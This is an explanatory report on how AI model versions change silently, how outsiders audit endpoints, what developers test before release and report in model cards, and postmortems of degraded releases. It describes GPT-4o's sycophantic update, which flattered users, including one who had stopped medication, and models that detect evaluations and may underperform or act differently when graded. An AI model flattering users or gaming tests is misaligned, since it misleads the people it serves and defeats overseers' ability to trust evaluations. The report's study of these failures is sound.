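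The version on LMArena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, changed its rules and added the public version of Maverick. AI News reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

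In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry had the word "Experimental" in its name. The label was accurate, but readers took the score as evidence about the model they could download, which was a different version. *The Llama 4 Herd* recommends that anyone reporting results name the exact file they tested and ideally its revision. For a model behind an API, the nearest equivalent would be to name the snapshot, settings, provider and date.

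### Detecting a change with benchmarks

The easiest check is to read the API's response. Gemini's response includes a field with the version that answered, which a program can compare with the version it requested. This check depends on the provider filling in the field correctly, so the developers on Google's forum compared the outputs instead of relying on it.

Another approach is to give the model the same questions at different times. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each version 500 primes and 500 composite numbers and asked whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

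Most of GPT-4's decline in accuracy came from the June version not following an instruction, which suggests that it hadn't lost its mathematical ability. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The March version did this and wrote 638 characters on average. The June version wrote about four, usually just "No", and classed 98.7% of the numbers as not prime, which was bound to score about 50%. When the researchers left out the request for reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6%. The change would therefore matter mainly to people whose prompts relied on that instruction.

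As Chauvin and colleagues point out, OpenAI offered the two versions separately, under different dates, so the experiment shows only how much one version can differ from the next. It doesn't show that models change without notice, although it is often taken as proof of that. Chauvin and colleagues also describe DailyBench, a project that looked for unannounced changes by running a benchmark on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

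### Statistical tests on outputs

A benchmark can miss a change that doesn't affect its questions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead tested whether two sources give the same distribution of outputs. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from a reference copy of the model and from the provider's endpoint, the address at which the provider offers the model. For any two answers to the same prompt, the similarity k is the share of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

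MMD = (average k among reference answers) + (average k among endpoint answers) − 2 × (average k between the two sets)

Suppose reference answers match each other at 10% of positions, endpoint answers match each other at 12%, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer at 9%. The MMD is 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.04. If both sets came from the same distribution, the MMD would be close to zero. To check whether 0.04 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If very few shuffles give a value as high as 0.04, the two sources probably differ.

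Gao and colleagues first tried this test on models they had altered themselves. They quantised some, which means they stored the weights less precisely to save memory and money. They watermarked others, adding a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. It was much worse at detecting a small reduction in precision.

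They then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven had different output distributions from the weights Meta had published. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect outputs. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed.

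A change in a model's output distribution doesn't necessarily make its answers worse. When Gao and colleagues compared MMD with accuracy on programming problems, they found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.392). The test is also easiest to use when the weights are public, because the tester can run a reference copy. Customers of a closed model such as GPT or Gemini can compare its answers only with ones they saved earlier, so they need to start saving them before the model changes.

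### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to watch for changes. They send the prompt "x", ask for one token back, and record the probabilities the API returns for the most likely tokens. They then compare the average log probabilities from two periods and shuffle the samples to test whether the difference could be due to chance. In experiments on small open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions.

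The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, so a fixed name can be dependable. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, for which customers might have expected more stability. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

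Two of the suspected changes were on Microsoft's Azure cloud, including one to GPT-4o. Microsoft now promises that the weights of generally available models on Foundry are fixed. The finding doesn't show that Microsoft changed any weights, because the method cannot distinguish new weights from new software or hardware. The method also works only if the API returns probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned them.

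A dishonest provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this for open-weight models. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the provider and several from a reference copy, then ranks the provider's answer among the others. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. The paper tests how well this method detects a quantised model as that model handles more of the traffic.

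Some sellers may not be offering the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access under the names of well-known models. In model equality testing, one seller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave different outputs from the official versions on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. According to the paper, passing the test would not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the prompts the researchers tried.

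These tests can also be too sensitive. *KBF* (2026) notes that model equality testing reacts to changes in how a provider runs a model, even if the model is the same. Its own method compares the model's most probable answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge. Such changes affect these answers far less often. This makes the method better for identifying a model, but a customer whose results have got worse may also want to know about a change in the serving software.

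### Negative flips

None of these tests tells a customer which of their tasks will go wrong. For this it helps to count negative flips, the items that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose that two versions each answer 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 840 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 60 | 40 |

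The new version gets 60 questions wrong that the old version got right, which is one in 15 of the old version's correct answers. It also gets 60 questions right that the old version got wrong, so both versions score 90%, and a report that gives only the score would not show these changes.

The negative flips and the improvements may be on different topics. If 100 of the questions concern tenancy deposits, and these include 30 of the negative flips but only five of the improvements, accuracy on that topic falls by 25 percentage points. A housing charity would find the new version much worse, even though the overall score is the same.

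However, the same table could come from a model that has not changed. Suppose it always gets 750 of the questions right and has a 60% chance on each of the other 250. It would score about 900 each time (750 + 0.6 × 250). If somebody ran the test twice, about 60 questions (0.6 × 0.4 × 250) would go from right to wrong, and about 60 from wrong to right. To tell a real change from chance, a tester should also run the old version against itself and repeat each question several times. This is possible only while the old version is available.

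Real updates can cause negative flips even when the average improves a lot. In one test, Chen and colleagues asked the models to count the "happy numbers" in a given range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% in March to 48.2% in June, but its answers to 77.2% of the questions changed. It could have been right both times on at most the other 22.8%, so at least 7.8% of the questions, or 39 out of 500, must have gone from right to wrong. Some of these flips may have been due to chance, since the researchers used a low temperature but not zero.

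### Whether providers should freeze models

The main argument against freezing models is that a frozen model keeps its faults. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, Kilpatrick wrote that the new version would make fewer errors in function calling, which lets a model use other software, for example to look up an order. Google wrote that the June version also addressed complaints about style and structure. A small business that set up a chatbot and never looked at it again would have received these improvements automatically, but with a frozen model its chatbot would have kept making the old errors until somebody changed the model name in its program.

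Keeping old models running also costs money. In September 2026, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, to ensure enough capacity for both old and new work. A provider that released a new version every month and kept each one for a year would have to run 12 versions at once.

A provider can repair a model without changing which model an existing name refers to. It can release the repaired model under a new name, tell customers when it will retire the old one, and run both for a while. Customers can request a fixed snapshot by its own name if they want stability, or use an alias that the provider redirects to newer versions if they want automatic improvements. Google already had "latest" aliases for some Gemini models before 2025, so it could have offered automatic updates without redirecting a dated name.

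An overlap between models works only if it is long enough and includes a suitable replacement. Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash were both available for 36 days, which is probably enough time to compare them, but customers had no published end date to plan around. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a customer knew that Google planned to retire both models on 17 June 2026, but the next-generation models they could see were still previews. Google was still running the 2.5 models in September. The customer who used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a core decision criterion had asked for dates because they too needed time to check the replacement.

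If a provider discovers that a snapshot gives dangerous medical advice, it shouldn't keep the snapshot running for six months just because some customers have pinned it. Urgent problems like this justify an exception to a long overlap, but improvements to coding or formatting don't.

Eventually a provider has to switch off every old snapshot, and some customers will have missed the emails announcing the shutdown. The provider can redirect their requests to a newer model or return an error. A redirect keeps a recipe app working, and its users won't much mind slightly different recipes. For software that sorts legal claims, an outage is probably better than a month of wrong decisions that nobody notices. Only the customer knows which kind of software they have, so the provider could ask them to choose between a redirect and an error when they first pin the model.

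## What developers test before release and what model cards report

Developers run many tests on a model before customers can use it, and some of those tests can block its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of this process. The company published it after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT's users.

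### OpenAI's checks before a ChatGPT update

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year to May 2025, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, it trained the model on examples of ideal responses and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Staff tested many small changes to this process separately, then combined them into one candidate, which went through four kinds of check.

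Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions that involve no real users. OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company used the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model.

In expert spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff have long conversations with the model to catch problems that the automated tests miss. These checks depend on the testers' judgement and taste.

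Safety evaluations test whether the model would help a malicious user do harm, and how it answers high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. If a model may be among the most capable yet, OpenAI also tests whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. People inside and outside the company then try to make the model misbehave, a practice called red teaming.

The last check is an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the candidate to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage with everyone else's. This is much like a canary release and has the same weakness, since a user who doesn't know that an answer is false may well give it a thumbs-up.

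### Blocking tests and tracked tests

The safety evaluations were the only tests that OpenAI described as able to block a launch, and they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI was also extending its tests for deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but it had used those tests "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly".

Suppose a new version invents a source in 6% of its answers, up from 4% in the old version. If the developer only tracks this rate, a manager may decide to release the model anyway because its coding has improved. If the developer has set a blocking limit of 5%, the release stops until further training brings the rate down or someone waives the limit.

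A developer can have good reasons to track a hallucination rate without making release depend on it. If the test is new and often mistakes correct answers for hallucinations, a strict limit could delay a good model. The developer may also need to track the rate over several versions to learn what limit is realistic. These reasons become weaker the longer people have relied on the model for facts.

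In the same account, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if it had only a proxy measurement or staff judgement to go on and the A/B test looked good. It did not give a numerical threshold for blocking a launch. OpenAI also planned to let users opt in to an "alpha" phase for some updates, and promised to list known limitations when announcing even small updates.

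OpenAI has since become more explicit about the limits of its testing. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later expanded the section on alignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as intended. In the change log, OpenAI warned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, signs that the model detected it was being tested, and gaps in monitoring.

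In its shorter safety overview, OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra responded more safely to difficult requests from real use and red teaming, and refused fewer harmless requests. But a test that can block a release needs a minimum standard, and a model can beat its predecessor without meeting one. Neither the comparison nor the warning shows whether a bad hallucination result would now stop a launch.

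### The version that the developer tested

Developers do not always test the exact version they release. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) discloses that xAI ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", a copy of the model saved shortly before the final one. The difference may be tiny, but xAI's customers cannot check what changed. Fedora, by contrast, would not release a build based on tests of a near-final one.

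Anthropic releases its top model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. One system card covers both.

For some properties, developers can reasonably test one form of a model and apply the result to the other. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June 2026, it reported that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and reasoned that Fable 5 would be similar because the weights were the same. The argument is weaker for a biology question, where Fable's safeguards may stop it from answering. The two forms are also easy to confuse. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for that pair, Anthropic corrected "Mythos"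 to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) never calls the model a preview, although Google has sold it only as one. Developers can request the model under two names, `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` and `gemini-3.1-pro-preview-customtools`. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* page describes the second as a separate endpoint for people who combine their own tools with bash, a command-line program. The card does not mention this endpoint, so developers who use it can't tell whether the card's results apply.

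The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for ten topics, including training data and known limitations. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, so anyone checking the limitations of 3.1 Pro, which is on sale, has to read the card for a discontinued model. The review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* describes the newer card as thin.

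The card also seems to contain text left over from older cards. One footnote to its safety table discusses the order of the rows in the card for 2.5 Flash-Lite. Another explains scores for instruction following, which the table does not include, and gives Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison for tone, while the column heading gives Gemini 3.0 Pro. These slips are probably harmless, but they make it harder to be sure which models Google compared.

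### Capability results

Developers publish many capability results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page gives 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test). Scores this high leave almost no room for a later version to do better, so the same tests can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is an improvement.

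Microsoft (2026) ran its own comparison when it made GPT-6.2 Astra generally available on Foundry on 17 November. It found that the new model had higher average accuracy than GPT-6 Astra and used substantially fewer output tokens, which makes each task cheaper. A higher average can hide negative flips, which are cases the older model got right and the newer one gets wrong. Microsoft sensibly advises customers to run their own evaluations when choosing between models, so customers still need to test a model sold as "enterprise-ready from day one".

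Google published its main results for Gemini 4 Argon as an image of a table. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit carried out largely by AI, counted 19 rows in the image. Argon had the best score on 13, tied on one and was behind on five. Mashable counted 18 results and 14 top scores. According to the audit, Google produced Argon's score itself on ten rows. The audit found outside support for Argon's lead, citing the Vals Index. Argon scored 68.90 on that index, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Google left out of its table, came next with 67.04.

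Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 emphasises individual achievements. In testing before release, the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, and it solved two open problems in black hole physics. Such results show that the model can do something very difficult at least once, but a business that wants a model to read invoices needs to know how often it gets an easy task wrong.

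A high score also means less if the test questions were in the training data. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documents for 41 entries, each covering one release or a group of variants, from 17 families of models with public weights. No entry met the paper's criterion for reporting the overlap between training and test data, though some developers had measured it for selected benchmarks.

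### Honesty results

Published honesty results are fewer and harder to compare. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on honesty in the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for programmers, calls the earlier Fable 5's 319-page card candid about how the model fails when it runs unattended. That is useful, but a customer comparing two models also needs a rate for each from the same test.

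xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) treats honesty as the absence of lying, which it defines as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". xAI measures the rate of lying with a modified version of MASK, a set of questions that test whether a model faithfully reports what it believes. The card also names sycophancy and overconfidence as harmful tendencies. During training, xAI uses another language model to judge how bad such behaviour is and lowers the reward accordingly.

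A customer can't easily use xAI's result to choose between Grok and Claude, because the changes to MASK make that result hard to compare even with other developers' results on the original version. The text of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card contains no honesty figure. Its closest entry, for tone, measures how objective the model sounds when it refuses a request.

A model's ranking also depends on the choice of measure. If a test rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, a model that knows a lot can come first even if it often guesses when it should admit that it doesn't know. The same model could do badly on a measure of how often it guesses. Its developer could truthfully cite the first result in a press release, though a hospital might care more about the second.

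Some of the most useful evidence on honesty appears in model card sections about other topics. The Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two scientific problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem. Anthropic ran the exercise to assess biological risk, but the finding is also relevant to scientists deciding how far to trust the model's assessment of its own work.

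### Stated thresholds

The clearest thresholds in these documents are limits on dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and sets a lower alert threshold for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert thresholds for weapons, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. It reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

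The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card gives some detail on how close the model came to the alert threshold. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the model averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google DeepMind still placed the model's average score below the threshold, but the card does not give the threshold as a number.

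These limits matter for public safety, but they only set maximums, and a buyer usually wants to know that a model meets some minimum. Passing them doesn't show that a model is good enough for anything, since a model that could hardly write a working program would pass them all.

The 3.1 Pro card includes one minimum standard. Google DeepMind reports that the model met the "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which its expert teams had developed. This is close to a certificate because it names a property and reports that the model met a required standard for it. But the card gives neither the thresholds nor the model's scores, so a school can't judge how demanding the standard was. The model was also a preview, so passing this test can't distinguish a generally available model from a preview.

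Google DeepMind reports the results of its automated safety tests only as changes from Gemini 3 Pro: +0.10% for text, −0.33% for images and −0.08% for unjustified refusals. Without the starting rates, a reader can't tell whether the model breaks the safety policy in one test out of 1,000 or one in ten. It is also unclear from the numbers alone whether an increase is an improvement. The card describes them as changes in performance, but it calls the increase for text "non-egregious", which suggests that violations went up slightly.

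Thresholds can also be vague. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what result would have counted as reaching it. In the exercise on scientific problems, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model therefore seems more useful than Opus 5.5 but not yet very dangerous, and Anthropic had to judge whether that was enough to reach the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the company usually judges well, but disagrees with its decision that the model had not reached a separate threshold for autonomy.

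*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* finds that developers commonly compress their internal evidence into scorecards and statements about thresholds, which they tie to a named company policy. The article puts Meta's Muse Spark in a newer group whose documents are much more explicit about thresholds and outside evaluations. This is progress, although readers still have to trust the developer about any evidence the documents leave out.

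### Outside testers

Outside testers could reduce the need for that trust. The Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card includes a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and a section on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

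Google used to disclose less. According to the AI Agent Index, Google said that outside raters help test the Gemini app but did not name them. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers to specialists "outside of the model development team", who could easily be other Google employees. Third parties also test models after release. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview set several records in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

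The table lists the main published facts about five current models. A dash means only that there is nothing to enter; the developer may still have tested the property.

| Model | Version and stage | Capability | Honesty | Compared with | Threshold | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | One model, two sets of safeguards; Fable open to all, Mythos by application | Formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours | Own section in the card; overestimates how new its ideas are | Opus 5.5, in the biology assessment | Biology and autonomy; Anthropic decided that it had reached neither | METR; UK AI Security Institute |
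| GPT-6 Astra | Selected customers first | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | – | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GA on Microsoft Foundry | Higher average accuracy than GPT-6 Astra | – | GPT-6 Astra | – | Microsoft, which resells it |
| Gemini 4 Argon | GA | Best score on 13 of 19 rows | – | Rival companies' models | Critical capability levels | Yes, for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation |
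| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sold as a preview; the card names no stage | 1.27 on RE-Bench | No figure in the card's text | Gemini 3 Pro | Child safety: passed, values not given; critical capability levels: not reached | None named in the card |

### Models that recognise a test

Developers who rely on pre-release results assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved three tests of situational awareness, the ability to work out facts about its own situation, almost 100% of the time. No earlier model had solved them consistently, and one of the three concerned how often the model is overseen. Its results on the other situational awareness tests were less consistent, so Google DeepMind classified it as below the alert threshold.

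OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a section on "verbalized metagaming," in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Google's report on Argon covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on weapons. According to Digital Applied, the Fable 5 card describes how the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being graded.

A model that detects a test could underperform on dangerous tasks and so stay under a capability ceiling, or answer more truthfully than usual and so pass an honesty test. Ordinary software cheats on tests only if somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen's did on emissions tests. A language model may do so without its developer intending it, so the developer may have to look for this behaviour. A high honesty score is therefore better evidence if the developer also reports how often the model appeared to detect that it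 was being tested.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro from preview to stable

If the stable label certified something about a model's quality, the developer would presumably check that quality before promoting a preview. The best-documented promotion is Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On 5 June 2025, Google released an upgraded preview and announced in the same post that this model would become the generally available, stable version in a couple of weeks. Google described it as ready for "enterprise-scale applications".

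Google supported this with benchmark results. The model gained 24 Elo points on LMArena. Under the standard Elo formula, the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)) ≈ 0.53

People would prefer the new version to the old one about 53% of the time, excluding ties. The new version also gained 35 points on WebDevArena, a similar contest for building web pages, which means people would prefer it there about 55% of the time. Both contests measure which output people like better, and the improvements are modest.

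Twelve days later, on 17 June, Google made the model stable. *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) described it as having "no changes from the 06-05 preview". Google also made Gemini 2.5 Flash stable that day, without changes from its latest preview. Flash's price per million tokens rose from $0.15 to $0.30 for input and fell from $3.50 to $2.50 for output.

In software engineering, releasing the tested copy unchanged is good practice. The June preview worked as a release candidate, and the benchmark results Google published for it also applied to the stable version. A release candidate is supposed to be able to fail, but Google announced on the day the preview came out that it would become the stable version, and did not publish which faults would have prevented that. Fedora also sets its release dates in advance, but it publishes what would delay them.

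In *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, Doshi (2025) told developers they could now build production applications "with confidence". Doshi thanked them for their feedback and named four companies, including Snap, that had been using the latest versions in production for a few weeks. The June version of Pro had been public for less than two weeks. "A few weeks" fits Flash better, since its preview dated from 20 May, though some companies may have had Pro early.

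The promotion could still have certified useful things about the service. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick wrote that the aim was to let more customers build on the model in production, so Google may have checked that it had the capacity to serve many more of them. It may also have trained support staff and confirmed that the service stayed up under load. Twelve days of live use could have exposed crashes or very slow responses. Together, these steps would justify some confidence in the service.

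In its posts of 5 and 17 June, Google did not identify any test that the model passed between those dates. Nor did it report how often the model made things up, how it compared with the May preview on customers' own tasks, or what live use had revealed about its answers. The weights were the same on both days, so the model was as accurate and honest on 17 June as it had been on 5 June.

In *Gemini 2.5 Pro's stable release doesn't feel like a finished product*, a post on Google's forum, a developer who had started with the March preview wrote that the stable version ignored instructions, made things up and was "grossly sycophantic". The developer also wrote that, unlike the March version, it did not push back when the user was wrong, and that it kept the June preview's flaws, as one would expect if Google had changed nothing. This is one person's impression, without test results or examples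 that others could check. Google had already withdrawn the older versions, so users could no longer compare them side by side.

### What promotion changes in the documents

The GA label did bring more published information in this case. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. That report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, the day the model became generally available. Google updated the model card ten days later.

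Promotion doesn't always have this effect. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the card for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as last updated on 3 March 2026, the day the model came out as a preview and two months before Google made it generally available. Perhaps nothing in the card needed changing, but customers could not use it to find out what Google had learned in those two months.

Developers now give limited groups access to a model before its public release, which serves some of the purposes of a preview. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported on 30 September that a very limited group of testers had access to Argon, with a focus on defending against cyberattacks. Google planned to widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 13 October that the model was available to everyone.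 OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Astra in stages. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Constellation Research, 2026), customers in its Daybreak programme got the model first, then a selected group, with broad availability to follow.

Staged access like this could support a stronger label than the promotion of Gemini 2.5 Pro did, because Google made wider access depend on a judgement about the model. That judgement would mean more to customers if Google published what it looked for and what the testers found.

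### Tests that developers do not publish

Developers may run tests that they don't report in a model card. In April 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was in use but had no model card, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release, with "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". There is no particular reason to doubt this, since a company that has built a model worth billions has a strong incentive to find out whether it works.

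Developers sometimes decide that a model doesn't need a report. Fortune wrote that OpenAI would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI may still have tested GPT-4.1 as carefully as it tested the models with reports.

Islam and Zaman scored each entry in their study on 24 items about how the developer had trained the underlying model. A zero means that the developer did not disclose enough, not that it skipped the step. Newer models often came with less information. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's models went from 6 points to 3, so its customers know less about how it trained the newer ones, though DeepSeek itself presumably knows as much as it did before.

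Private tests can improve a model, which benefits customers even if they never see the results. But they can't show customers what a label certifies, because nobody outside the company can tell which property it tested or what counted as a pass. If Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for invented facts in June 2025 and would have held it back for a bad result, publishing the highest error rate it would accept and the model's score would have given "stable" a meaning that customers could use.

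## Failures that pre-release tests did not stop

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each released a change that made a widely used model behave worse, then reversed it after users complained or staff noticed. The companies' own postmortems are the best public evidence of what pre-release tests can miss. In most cases, the developer had not changed the model's weights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

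On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what pleased them at the expense of what was true or good for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident.

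The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the real figures, but invented ones can show how harmless changes add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a candle shop. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while signals based on users' reactions give the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the user signals make up a share w of the total, the rewards are:

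frank = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

flattering = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The frank answer scores higher when w is 0.2 (0.72 to 0.58), but the flattering answer scores higher when w is 0.4 (0.66 to 0.64). Two changes that each add 0.2 to w would therefore both look fine when tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

The combined update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in the A/B test. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, although it was against the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. The A/B test was also poorly suited to reveal the problem because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. In its first account, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A brief test would measure people's enjoyment of compliments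 but miss any harm from a month of them.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The update had good results, and OpenAI released it despite these few people's impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Experienced testers probably often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that cancelled an update every time would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to find out what the testers were reacting to. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions on sycophancy, one from Anthropic.

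OpenAI watched the early feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days and would have lasted longer if OpenAI had not kept the old version.

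OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its deployment process. Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that the company had not published any technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone to verify them. Georgetown Law also asked what threshold the update had needed to meet before release, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

### Three faults in Claude's servers, August and September 2025

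A model can also get worse without being retrained. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a drop in the quality of Claude's answers to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

The longest-lasting bug mistakenly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. According to the unofficial notes *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, it began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, which made the problem much worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour, on 31 August.

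The unofficial summary *a postmortem of three recent issues* describes the routing as "sticky". After one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. An average misrouting rate of 0.8% could therefore mean that a few users got bad answers repeatedly while the rest noticed no problem. Fewer than four in a million requests to Claude through Google's Vertex AI went to the wrong server.

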